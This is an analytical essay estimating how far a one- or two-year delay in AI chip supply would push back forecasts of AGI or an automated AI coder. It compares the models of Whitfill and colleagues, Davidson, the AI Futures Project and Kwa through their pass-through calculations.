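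That result warrants caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. The statement about compute covers only training, but the theory also depends on compute for experiments.

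Compute may still explain some individual jumps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did unusually well in the spring of 2026. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cause might be a one-off increase in training compute that the company can't sustain.

The acceleration in time horizons might also be smaller than it looks. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89. The newest models solve so many of the tasks that METR can barely measure their ability. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concludes that the recent speed-up could be a statistical artefact.

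AI may be improving more slowly at work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. The length of the tasks AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted.

Measurement problems with METR's tasks probably don't explain all of the acceleration. Epoch AI finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, including one based on mathematics benchmarks. It links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores have improved two to three times as fast as those of other models.

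### What the faster trend does to the delay

If the acceleration is real and compute growth did not cause it, the model has to change. The effect on the hardware delay depends on which part of the model changes.

Algorithms may now be improving partly for reasons unrelated to compute, in which case *r* is no longer 0. Suppose compute and its spillover still produce the old doubling every 196 days, and the new source accounts for the rest of the growth. The pass-through is then 89/196, or 0.45, and a one-year hardware delay pushes the forecast date back by 5 to 6 months. With the more cautious doubling time of 131 days, the pass-through is 0.67 and the forecast date moves back by 8 months.

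Alternatively, each doubling of effective compute may now lengthen the time horizon by more than it used to, perhaps because new training methods teach models to carry out long tasks better. AI would reach every milestone sooner, but all growth would still come from compute and its spillover into algorithms. The pass-through would remain 1, so a one-year hardware delay would still push each milestone back by a full year.

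The switch to reasoning models could also have been a one-time gain, a possibility Kwa and colleagues considered in 2025. Training models to take long sequences of actions might have sped up growth permanently, or it might have used up easy improvements that researchers can't repeat. In the second case, growth eventually returns to its old rate. The arrival date is still earlier than the old trend implied, but a later hardware delay has its full effect again.

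The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, so a one-year hardware delay could plausibly delay progress by about 5 to 12 months. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms partly offsetting the slowdown. That implies that each year of hardware delay would delay progress by less than a year. Joel Becker is an author of both papers, so the full-year result is better read as what follows if compute is the bottleneck than as METR's settled view.

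### The acceleration that the model rules out

Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more hardware. In the main model, extra research labour from people or AI systems makes no difference because experimental compute is always the bottleneck. They say the forecasts hold only if that is a good approximation, or until such an acceleration begins.

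That point may not be far away. Kwa and colleagues thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. By May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but considers the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and does little research entirely on its own.

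If AI labour speeds up research, algorithms have a source of progress that Whitfill and colleagues left out. AI labour would reduce the pass-through if it kept growing while hardware did not. But AI labour runs on chips, so a hardware delay also limits how much of it a company can use.

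## Davidson's takeoff model, where AI labour feeds back into research

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gives AI labour a central role in research, whereas the main model of Whitfill and colleagues leaves it out. In Davidson's model, AI that can do only part of human work already helps improve algorithms and chips, and companies use those improvements to train more capable AI. A delay in chip deliveries therefore slows research as well as training, and slower research delays the next generation of AI.

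Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model at Open Philanthropy by extending Cotra's model. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from doing a substantial part of human work to being able to do all of it. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduces a website where readers can enter their own assumptions.

The milestone is full automation, the date when AI could readily automate every cognitive task in the economy, whether or not employers have replaced anyone by then. "Readily" means that switching to AI would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. Reaching the milestone requires AI that is good enough to do the tasks and enough compute to run the copies that would replace everyone who does them now.

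### The requirement and the gap

Davidson's central estimate is that training AGI would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times Cotra's median for a transformative model, because he expects AGI to be harder to build. He estimates that an AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, would take 10^32 FLOP. Effective compute therefore has to grow by four orders of magnitude for AI to get from 20% to 100% of these tasks.

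The evidence for the size of this gap is weak. Extrapolations of language models' test scores suggested that they would master the easiest benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less compute than the hardest, and real jobs vary more than benchmarks do. Studies of human brain size and IQ suggest a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude. Davidson chose four but considered anything from one to eight plausible.

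If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap makes full automation arrive sooner, because AI becomes useful at a lower level of effective compute and starts speeding up research earlier. Cotra's model would suggest the opposite, since in that model AI has no effect until the last requirement is met.

### How partly capable AI speeds up research

The model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run as

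software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Research improves the first two. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of all the research done so far doubles the efficiency of software 1.25 times and the FLOP that a dollar buys 5.2 times. His full-length *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simplified equation for the yearly research input:

*I* = *L*^(1−*f*) × *C*^*f*.

*L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI does. Doubling AI's compute raises the research input by 19% if AI does a quarter of the tasks, and by 68% if it does three-quarters. A bigger training run raises *f*, and more chips or better software raise *C*, so progress speeds up.

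AI labour speeds up research less in the simulated version, which limits how far abundant AI workers can make up for tasks that still need people. It also reserves a fixed share of research for inputs that cognitive work cannot replace, namely laboratory equipment in chip research and physical compute for experiments in software research.

Investment also grows in response to AI. Davidson assumes that governments and companies "wake up" to AI's economic potential once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. Real spending on chip research then starts growing by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and factories expand at the fastest rate he estimates is possible, about 22% a year. AI's contribution to economic growth adds more money for chips.

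At first, hiring more people does more for research than AI does. AI becomes the larger source of growth in research once it handles about a quarter of the tasks, or somewhat more after allowing for bottlenecks. In the best-guess simulation, AI's contribution to research shortens the time from 20% to 100% automation from about 12 years to 5. Compared with Cotra's model, this feedback brings the arrival date forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending brings it forward by about two.

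### Following a late chip through the model

The table shows which effects of a hardware shortage the equations contain.

| Effect of a shortage | In the equations? |
|---|---|
| The largest training run is smaller | Yes |
| AI can do fewer research tasks | Yes, because this depends on the largest training run |
| Labs run fewer AI workers | Yes |
| Researchers run fewer experiments | Yes, as a fixed share of software research |
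| New investment starts later | Yes, through the 6% threshold and economic growth |
| Labs respond by giving the largest run more of their chips | No, the share rises at a preset pace up to a cap |
| Chip prices rise and investors change their plans | No |

The first two links matter most. Davidson found that a lack of compute for running AI rarely holds back automation, because any company that can afford a training run that large can also run huge numbers of copies. In his central case, there would be enough compute to run about ten trillion AGIs by the time anyone trained the first one. Compute for running AI would matter more if AGI needed a much smaller training run.

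In Davidson's model, the surge in investment after "wake up" begins only when AI reaches a certain ability, so a hardware shortage that postpones this ability also postpones the money for the next expansion. This makes a hardware delay harder to recover from than in Cotra's model, where spending rises on fixed dates.

### What moves the arrival date

Davidson's best-guess inputs give full automation in 2044. Epoch AI also ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. In these runs, the chance of full automation was 10% by 2030, 50% by 2043 and 80% by 2070. The table shows how much some of the assumptions matter.

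| Change in assumption | Effect on the arrival date |
|---|---|
| AGI requires 10^33 FLOP, with a gap of three orders of magnitude | 6 years earlier |
| AGI requires 10^39 FLOP, with a gap of six orders of magnitude | 6 years later |
| Random runs use requirements centred on 10^31 FLOP | Median about 10 years earlier |
| Research improves software twice as much | About 3 years earlier |
| Longer thinking at the time of use replaces some training | About 5 years earlier |

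None of these is a hardware delay, and Davidson's published ranking compares the inputs by their effect on the speed of takeoff, not on the arrival date. The table still suggests that even a two-year shift from late hardware would be small compared with the uncertainty about the training requirement.

### The 2025 update

An early 2025 update to the model moved the predicted date of full automation from about 2040, as in the interactive version, to about 2030. The first of its two changes was to use Epoch AI's measured growth rates, which have effective compute growing about 12x a year instead of 2.5x. That change alone moved the date to late 2034.

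The second change reduced the training requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The update assumed that the best AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and worked upwards from there. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. The round figure of 2030 is an average over three scenarios, with arrival in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035.

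The 2.5% figure is closer to an informed guess than a measurement, and the update treats anything from 1% to 10% as plausible. The update's fastest scenario, in which AI can do every task by the end of 2026, already looks unlikely, given how little research AI does on its own at Anthropic.

The new growth rates reduce the pass-through, which is the share of a hardware delay that carries over to the AGI date. In the interactive version of the model, software improved by roughly 1.25x a year, so physical compute in the largest run must have grown about 2x to give 2.5x overall. The pass-through was therefore 0.76, and a one-year slip would delay AGI by 9 months before any feedback from AI. At the new rates, with physical compute growing 4.5x a year and algorithms improving 3x, the pass-through is 0.58. A one-year slip then delays AGI by 7 months and a two-year slip by 14.

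The 9-month figure applies only while the largest training run can take a growing share of the world's chips. With the interactive version's original settings, that share reached its cap in about 2029, and physical compute then grew by only about 25% a year. Software was improving at about the same rate, so the pass-through fell to 0.5. A one-year slip after that point would therefore have moved the original 2040 date by about 6 months, again before counting feedback.

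The update also in effect assumes a compute spillover, because it slows algorithmic progress along with hardware. To allow for rising costs, its central scenario slows the growth of physical compute from 4x a year to 2.5x by the early 2030s. It also slows algorithmic progress from 3x a year to 2.25x, on the grounds that the supply of good researchers may grow more slowly. Compute growth falls by 0.68 doublings a year and algorithmic progress by 0.41, so the scenario loses 0.6 doublings of algorithmic progress for each doubling of hardware it loses.

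Applying that ratio to a schedule slip gives a pass-through of 0.9, so a one-year hardware delay moves the AGI forecast back 11 months instead of 7. Continued hiring during a chip shortage would shorten that setback, but probably not to 7 months. The update's figure of 3x a year for algorithmic progress depends on assuming that research inputs grow 2.4x a year, much faster than OpenAI's staff has grown.

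### What the feedback does to a slip

Neither Davidson nor the update reports a run with a schedule slip, but the simplified equations show how the feedback changes the result. Suppose that physical compute grows by *h* doublings a year and that human researchers alone would improve algorithms by *a* doublings a year. AI does a fraction *f* of software research, and each doubling of cumulative research gives *r* doublings of software. If *f* stays fixed for long enough, effective compute grows by *x* doublings a year, where

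*x* = *h* + (1 − *f*)*a* + *rfx*.

The last term is the contribution of AI researchers, which depends on effective compute itself. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*h* + (1 − *f*)*a*) / (1 − *rf*).

A slip of *d* years removes *hd* doublings of hardware. Because the loss also weakens AI research, effective compute eventually ends up *hd*/(1 − *rf*) doublings behind. Dividing this by *x* gives the shift in the arrival date:

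*d* × *h* / (*h* + (1 − *f*)*a*).

The factor 1 − *rf* cancels out because feedback increases the loss and speeds up the recovery by the same proportion. The remaining effect comes from human researchers, who can keep working during a hardware delay but matter less as AI takes over their work. The table uses the updated rates of 4.5x for physical compute and 3x for algorithms.

| Share of software research done by AI | Pass-through | Shift from a one-year slip | Shift from a two-year slip |
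|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 25% | 0.65 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 50% | 0.73 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 75% | 0.85 | 10 months | 20 months |

These are long-run values. With *r* at 1.25, the formula stops working when AI does 80% of software research, because growth then accelerates without limit. The formula also leaves out experiments, which would raise the pass-through further. AI's share of the research would not stay fixed, however. In the update's central scenario, AI systems can do about 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 and half of them a year later, so the weaker research has little time to add up to a large loss. The shift from an early one-year slip would then probably be closer to 7 or 8 months than to 10.

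In Davidson's model, growth accelerates when AI becomes capable enough to cause it. If a chip shortage leaves AI seven months behind before the acceleration starts, the acceleration also starts about seven months late, and so does everything after it. The simple formula would shrink the shift almost to nothing, because a lost doubling takes less time to make up when growth is faster near full automation, but this holds only if the acceleration comes on its original date.

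A one-year hardware shortage could set progress back by most of a year if it came early, but by far less if it began during the acceleration. In Davidson's random runs, the median time for software to double is 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, but about 0.2 years when it is one year away. At the faster pace, software would double about five times during a one-year halt in hardware. Davidson also thinks a software-only singularity is more likely than not once AGI exists, in which case the halt might not stop the acceleration.

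The update includes the closest thing to a published test of hardware growth. Raising the growth in chip spending after "wake up" from 19% to 40% a year shortened takeoff in the central scenario by only about four months, because too little time remained after "wake up" for new factories to make much difference.

### Giving the largest run more of the chips

Moving chips from other work into the largest training run can make up for a shortage only until that run reaches its maximum share. Davidson thought that, as of 2022, the largest run had room to grow by three to four orders of magnitude this way. He put the realistic limit at about 10% of the world's yearly compute, which a run could reach by, for example, using 30% of all capacity for four months. He expected much of that room to be gone by 2030.

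Epoch AI's more recent figure for a frontier run's share of leading AI chips is 2.5%, so the share could grow fourfold before reaching Davidson's 10% limit. This comparison is rough because Davidson's limit refers to a wider range of chips. If the stock of chips grows 2.3x a year and training compute grows 4.5x, the largest run's share roughly doubles every year and would reach 10% in about two years.

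If the hardware stock stops growing for a year while the share used for training keeps rising at its usual pace, training compute falls behind by a factor of 2.3. AGI then arrives about 4 months later, before accounting for feedback from AI labour into research. If labs raise the share faster, they can replace all the missing compute and avoid any delay for now.

But raising the share early leaves less room to raise it later. Once the share reaches its 10% cap, the largest run is again 2.3x smaller than it would have been. From then on, effective compute grows only as fast as the chip stock and algorithms allow, so later milestones come about 5 months late. Reallocation therefore offsets a delay shortly before full automation better than one several years before it.

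The 4- and 5-month figures also leave out the loss of compute for experiments and AI researchers. In Davidson's model, the trade still makes sense as long as the size of the training run is what limits automation, which it usually is.

### The lag already built in

The model already includes an average one-year delay between designing a better chip and putting it into production, but labs can use better software immediately on every chip they own. The model also keeps the existing stock of chips separate from each year's production, so even a large improvement in new chips takes time to raise total capacity.

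The normal forecast already includes this lag. A slip would add another year, but it would be milder than a halt in hardware growth because factories would keep producing chips to older designs. In the update, FLOP per dollar improves by 35% to 60% a year. A one-year slip would therefore lose about 0.4 to 0.7 doublings, or one to two months of growth at the updated rates.

The lag matters more close to full automation. When AI is speeding up research every month, the newest chip designs may not reach data centers in time to affect when AGI arrives, but the newest algorithms can. With a longer lag, more of the remaining progress therefore has to come from software. The model leaves out most other delays, including the months it takes to train and deploy an AI. Davidson expected these omissions to make his dates somewhat too early.

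### Objections to the feedback

One objection is that AI has usually taken much longer to match people than the model predicts. The research group AI Impacts found that AI took decades to cross the range of human ability in chess, Go and checkers, whereas in the model AI usually goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in under ten years. Davidson replies that investment in those games grew more slowly and that AI was not helping to improve itself. He adds that AI probably took much less time to go from the level of a paid professional to that of a champion, the range that matters for the economy. He still thinks the objection is important enough to need more research.

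If takeoff were slower, a hardware delay would probably postpone AGI by longer. AI would spend years doing a quarter or half of the research, long enough for a chip shortage to have its full effect on algorithms. The postponement would be closer to the 8 or 9 months in the middle of the table.

A second objection is that software research may depend too heavily on hardware for the feedback to run as Davidson describes. He includes this in his case for a slow takeoff, but answers that the model already gives compute for experiments a fixed role in software research. (A footnote in the full report says the simulation omits this bottleneck, though the main text and the summary both include it.) He also expects AGI to raise the cognitive labour available for software research more than tenfold, enough to produce superintelligence within about a year even if experiments slow progress.

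That answer works better for the period after AGI than for the years before it, because AI can't make up for a large loss of experiments while it does only a modest part of the research. Davidson's model gives a shift between those in Cotra's model and the model of Whitfill and colleagues. The exact size depends on how well AI researchers can work without new chips.

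## The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler version, where the delay may come too late to matter

The AI Futures Model, like Davidson's, makes AI research depend on chips as well as labour, but the milestone it forecasts may be less than two years away. A chip shortage that begins in 2028 can barely delay a milestone expected that summer. For forecasts this short, the effect of a hardware delay depends on when it starts as well as how long it lasts.

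The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built the AI Futures Model to predict when an AI company will have an automated coder. This is an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. This is a much lower bar than AGI, since people could still be better than the AI at deciding which experiments to run and what to learn from them.

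### From time horizons to an automated coder

Cotra and Davidson based their compute requirements on estimates of the human brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses METR's time horizons instead. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an automated coder would need. The model converts METR's trend over the years into a trend over effective compute, then extends it to that horizon to find the effective compute required. It then simulates the growth of compute, labour and AI assistance to estimate when effective compute will reach that level.

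Time horizons therefore only set the target. A hardware delay leaves the target where it was and slows the approach to it.

The target is hard to choose because nobody knows what time horizon would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, at first chose three years at 80% reliability. His colleague Eli Lifland chose about 130 years. Thomas Kwa of METR, the first author of its time-horizon paper, called values like these "complete overkill" in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). He thought AI could automate most coding well before reaching such horizons, leaving experiments and the choice of research directions as the bottleneck.

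### What chips do in the research equations

Kwa also summarised the model's equations there. Software efficiency, *S*, grows according to

*dS*/*dt* = *S*^(1−β) × *T* × *X*.

*T* is "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. *X* is the rate at which the company gets experiments done, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. The experiment rate combines compute, *C*, with coding labour, *L*:

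*X* = [*w* × (*C*^0.65)^ρ + (1 − *w*) × (*L*^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight *w* sets the relative importance of compute. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 give each input diminishing returns, so doubling the number of coders raises their contribution by only 41%. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, and a negative value makes labour and compute complements. If the number of AI coders grows while experimental compute stays fixed, each new coder adds less and research speed approaches a ceiling. The developers are very unsure how high that ceiling is. Their 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2x to 201x.

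The company divides its compute between training, experiments and AI coders in fixed percentages, so a shortage reduces all three. Kwa asked why the model didn't use the best division. The developers answered that "best" is hard to define, because a lab that wanted the strongest model by a deadline would put all its chips into experiments and then switch them all to training. A real lab could move some chips to wherever the shortage hurt most, so the model probably overstates the damage a little.

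Even without a hardware delay, the model assumes that compute growth will slow. Experimental compute grows about 3x a year at first and about 2x a year by 2030, and the AI Futures Project notes that growth in both compute and human labour slows the further out it projects. The December 2025 model put a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Roughly one of those years came from projecting slower growth in compute and labour, and another came from counting experimental compute as an input to research, which the older model had not done.

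### The forecasts in 2026

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

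The August update reports that the forecasts have become slightly shorter since then. It also adds two other ways to set the target, by extrapolating either AI companies' revenue or coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2x, that the excess over 1x doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20x. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that is spring 2028.

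All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo sees as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same few people chose the inputs to each method, and Lifland saw results from the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift estimates. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's forecasts were overconfident. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%.

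The simple uplift calculation doesn't include compute, so a hardware delay can't change its date. In the full model, uplift depends on effective compute, so the delay does affect the date. The compute projections have not changed since December 2025, although Halstead now expects AI companies to invest more than he expected then.

### Stopping compute growth for good

The developers have not published results for a one- or two-year delay. They have used an unreleased version of the model to test a more severe case, in which training and experimental compute permanently stop growing. Kokotajlo's parameters at the time gave a date of 2030 for the automated coder.

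If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the automated coder arrives in 2039, about nine years late. If it stops at the start of 2029, the automated coder arrives in March 2031, about one year late.

The gap is so large because the company keeps the chips it already has, so a stop slows progress only gradually. The developers estimate that experimental compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, so a permanent stop would eventually cut software progress to about 30% of its normal pace. Most of that slowdown would not happen within the remaining 14 months.

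The 2029 run also sets an upper limit on the delay in the standard test. A permanent stop pushes the forecast back by a year, so a one- or two-year slip starting at the same point can't push it back further. The 2027 run is much less informative about a slip, because most of its nine-year delay comes from growth never resuming.

Losing chips would slow progress far more than failing to get new ones. Simulations with a later version of the model suggest that a company that loses nine-tenths of its compute two years before the automated coder arrives would progress about five times more slowly than one whose compute stops growing.

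### Kwa's eight-parameter version

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Kwa published a version with eight, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It drops time horizons and research taste, and forecasts the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, *f*. The first equation describes software progress:

*dS*/*dt* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β).

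*L* is now human labour only. People work on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI takes over half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. Kwa assumes that AI does its own tasks so fast that they never hold up the rest. The second equation turns effective compute, *C* × *S*, into automation:

*f* = σ(*v* × (log(*CS*) − log *E*)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The curve never reaches 1, so some work always needs people. Kwa chose this to keep the forecast conservative.

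| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of research, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further software progress, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Slowness of automation, 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
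| Physical compute | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slowing from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

Effective compute has to grow 4.5x at the fast end of the range, and 67x at the slow end, to take AI from automating 50% of tasks to 73%.

A rough calculation explains Kwa's median date of 2032 for 99% automation. With every input in the middle of its range, going from 37.5% to 99% takes about 21 doublings of effective compute. If compute grows 2.6x a year and software 5x, effective compute doubles 3.7 times a year. Starting in January 2026, 21 doublings would then take five years and eight months, ending in late 2031. This calculation leaves out slower compute growth after 2029 and faster research from automation.

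Kwa calls the inputs educated guesses, and he spent about 15 hours on the whole exercise. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

### A schedule slip at Kwa's rates

Kwa did not run a hardware delay either, but his growth rates are enough for a first estimate. Physical compute grows by log₂ 2.6, or 1.38 doublings a year, and algorithms by log₂ 5, or 2.32. If algorithms carry on regardless, the pass-through is

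1.38 / (1.38 + 2.32) = 0.37.

A one-year hardware delay then pushes the forecast back by about 4.5 months, and a two-year delay by about 9. This is the smallest effect of any model so far, because Kwa attributes nearly two-thirds of the growth to algorithms.

His equation doesn't let them carry on regardless, though, since software progress depends on *C*. In the long run, each doubling of compute brings ζ/β doublings of software, the same kind of spillover as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. At mid-range values, α + ζ is 0.9 and labour's share is 0.235, so ζ is 0.69. Dividing by a β of 0.65 gives 1.06. A one-year slip removes 1.38 doublings of hardware and eventually another 1.46 of software, so the pass-through becomes

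(1.38 + 1.46) / (1.38 + 2.32) = 0.77.

The shift is now about 9 months for a one-year delay and 18 for a two-year delay. For the full AI Futures Model, the developers estimate that 70% of the growth in research effort comes from compute. At Kwa's growth rates, that gives a similar pass-through of 0.81, or about 10 months per year of delay.

These calculations ignore how automation feeds back into research, which a run of Kwa's public notebook would include. They also assume that software keeps improving 5x a year. At mid-range values, growth in compute and human labour could sustain only about 3.5x a year without help from automation. Lost progress would then take longer to recover, and the pass-through would rise to 0.9.

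Kwa's version may understate the effect of a late compute shortage because it simplifies how labour and compute combine. It multiplies them (a Cobb-Douglas function), so losing half the compute always cuts research output by the same percentage, however many AI workers there are. In the AI Futures Model, compute becomes more of a bottleneck as AI labour grows. Kwa defends his choice partly by arguing that the ratio of labour to compute doesn't change enough before 2035 to affect his dates much.

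### Why the start date matters

The long-run figures assume that the milestone is far enough away for the whole delay to take effect. If it is exactly one year away when the hardware freeze begins, and algorithms are unaffected, progress continues at 63% of its usual speed and the remaining year of progress takes 19 months. The milestone arrives 7 months late, and a freeze longer than 19 months would not delay it any further.

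| Time left when hardware stops | Shift from a one-year freeze | Shift from a two-year freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1 year | 4.5 months | 7 months |
| 18 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| 3 years | 4.5 months | 9 months |

A one-year freeze has its full effect on any milestone more than about seven and a half months away. For a two-year freeze, the milestone must be at least 15 months away.

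The cap on the delay is higher if algorithmic progress suffers from the lack of experiments. With mid-range values, and again without automation feedback, Kwa's software equation delays a milestone one year away by about 8 months under a one-year freeze and about 16 months under a two-year freeze. The second year adds to the delay because progress has slowed enough that the milestone has not been reached when that year begins. The AI Futures run that stopped compute in 2029 gave a 12-month delay for a milestone 14 months away. It includes both the damage to experiments and the help from AI coders, so it is probably the best guide to a long freeze that begins about a year before the milestone.

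The shift may also be smaller, because the company's chips keep training during the freeze. The simple formula leaves this out by multiplying the latest algorithms by a fixed amount of training compute. In August, the AI Futures Project began to simulate the leading company's training run, so that a software improvement helps only once the company has trained with it. Suppose that each day's training adds to the model's effective compute according to that day's algorithms. At Kwa's rates, and with algorithms unaffected by the freeze, the milestone one year away then arrives only about 4 months late, whether the freeze lasts one year or two. The long-run pass-through stays the same.

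Whether a shortage affects these forecasts could depend on when it starts. If physical compute stopped growing in January 2027, Kokotajlo's mid-2028 milestone would be 18 months away, and a two-year freeze would delay it by at least 9 months under the simple formula. If growth stopped in January 2028, the same freeze would delay it by about 4 months. Lifland's mid-2030 date is far enough away that the full delay would apply in either case. The memory and power shortages described earlier could easily come too late to affect Kokotajlo's date but still affect Lifland's.

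How far Kwa's 2032 date shifts also depends on whether the hardware delay postpones the slowdown in compute growth expected around 2029. If a one-year slip in 2027 leaves the slowdown on schedule and doesn't affect algorithms, the date shifts by about 5 months. If the slowdown also comes a year late, the date shifts by about 3.5 months.

### One parameter, twenty-one years

These shifts are small compared with the models' other uncertainties. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. According to Kwa's note for METR, changing this parameter can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

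If every doubling takes the same amount of effective compute, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. If each doubling takes slightly less than the one before, growth is "superexponential" and the horizon eventually becomes infinite. Even a slight reduction per doubling adds up over the doublings between a horizon of hours and one of years.

The AI Futures Project argues that growth in time horizons must eventually be superexponential. Someday an AI should be better than people at coding tasks of any length, and on the natural reading, such an AI has an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the curve must bend upwards at some point. Kokotajlo admits that the size of the bend is uncertain. In December 2025, assuming a pure exponential would have moved his own date five years later, to 2034, but combining that assumption with the faster recent trend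 would have moved it only to 2030.

A reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* pointed out a gap in the argument. The date would be earlier if an automated coder needed less effective compute, but the fact that the horizon must reach infinity doesn't show that it does. That fact only describes how the horizon measure relates to effective compute.

Kwa objects that the time horizon is too vague to support such a sensitive parameter. Nobody has defined what it means for an AI to have a three-year horizon. Such an AI might do a three-year project with as much feedback from a manager as a person would get, or with much less. He would rather measure how much AI speeds up research, which he expects to give much tighter estimates.

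By August the AI Futures forecasters had largely accepted the criticism. They called the uncertainty about superexponential growth a "huge" weakness of the time-horizon method and gave coding uplift the most weight. But estimates of uplift still vary widely. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was biased downwards, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4x in an internal survey that is probably biased upwards. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, an uplift of 4x puts the automated coder in the autumn of 2027 and an uplift of 1.2x puts it in the spring of 2029. This difference of about 20 months is larger than the delay from most of the two-year freezes above.

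Kwa's version gives steadier forecasts, though two inputs still shift them more than a typical hardware delay would. Raising β to 0.9, which makes software progress get harder faster, moves the median for 99% automation to 2034. The median passes 2036 only with both a high β and slow automation. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. He counts a slowdown in compute and labour growth around 2030 as part of such a wall only if it coincides with a lack of new breakthroughs and of new ways to turn spending into better AI.

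The disputed parameter also affects how far a hardware delay would push back the automated coder. If the coder is due in 2028, a freeze may start too late to delay it by more than a few months. If it is due in 2049, compute will by then be growing only about 1.5x a year on Kwa's projection, so growth lost in the 2020s would take a long time to make up. At his mid-range values, a one-year hardware delay would then push the coder back by more than two years, unless it also postponed the slowdown in compute growth.

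## Whether algorithmic progress makes up for missing hardware

Better algorithms get more out of every chip, but they can make up for a hardware delay only if they improve faster than the forecasts assume. The forecasts already include a severalfold improvement each year, with or without the delay, and the shifts in arrival date calculated so far account for it.

### What full cancellation would take

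At the rates Epoch AI measured, physical compute grows 3.6x a year and algorithms improve 3x, so effective compute grows 10.8x. If hardware stands still for a year, algorithms would have to improve 10.8x to keep effective compute on trend. That is 3.4 doublings instead of the usual 1.6, or more than twice their normal pace. In a two-year freeze, they would have to improve 117x instead of 9x.

The extra progress could also be spread over the years before the milestone. If the milestone is five years away, algorithms could make up the missing 3.6x by improving 3.9x a year instead of 3x. This cancels the delay only if the shortage causes the faster improvement. If algorithms were going to speed up to 3.9x a year anyway, the milestone would also have come sooner without the shortage, and a one-year freeze would still delay it by about 6 months.

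Fast ordinary algorithmic progress shortens the delay but never removes it. The pass-through, meaning the share of the hardware delay that carries over to the AGI forecast, falls below one half once algorithms improve by more than 3.6x a year. For it to fall below 0.2, algorithms would have to contribute more than four times as many doublings as hardware, which means improving by more than about 168x (3.6 to the fourth power) a year.

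### How fast algorithms have improved

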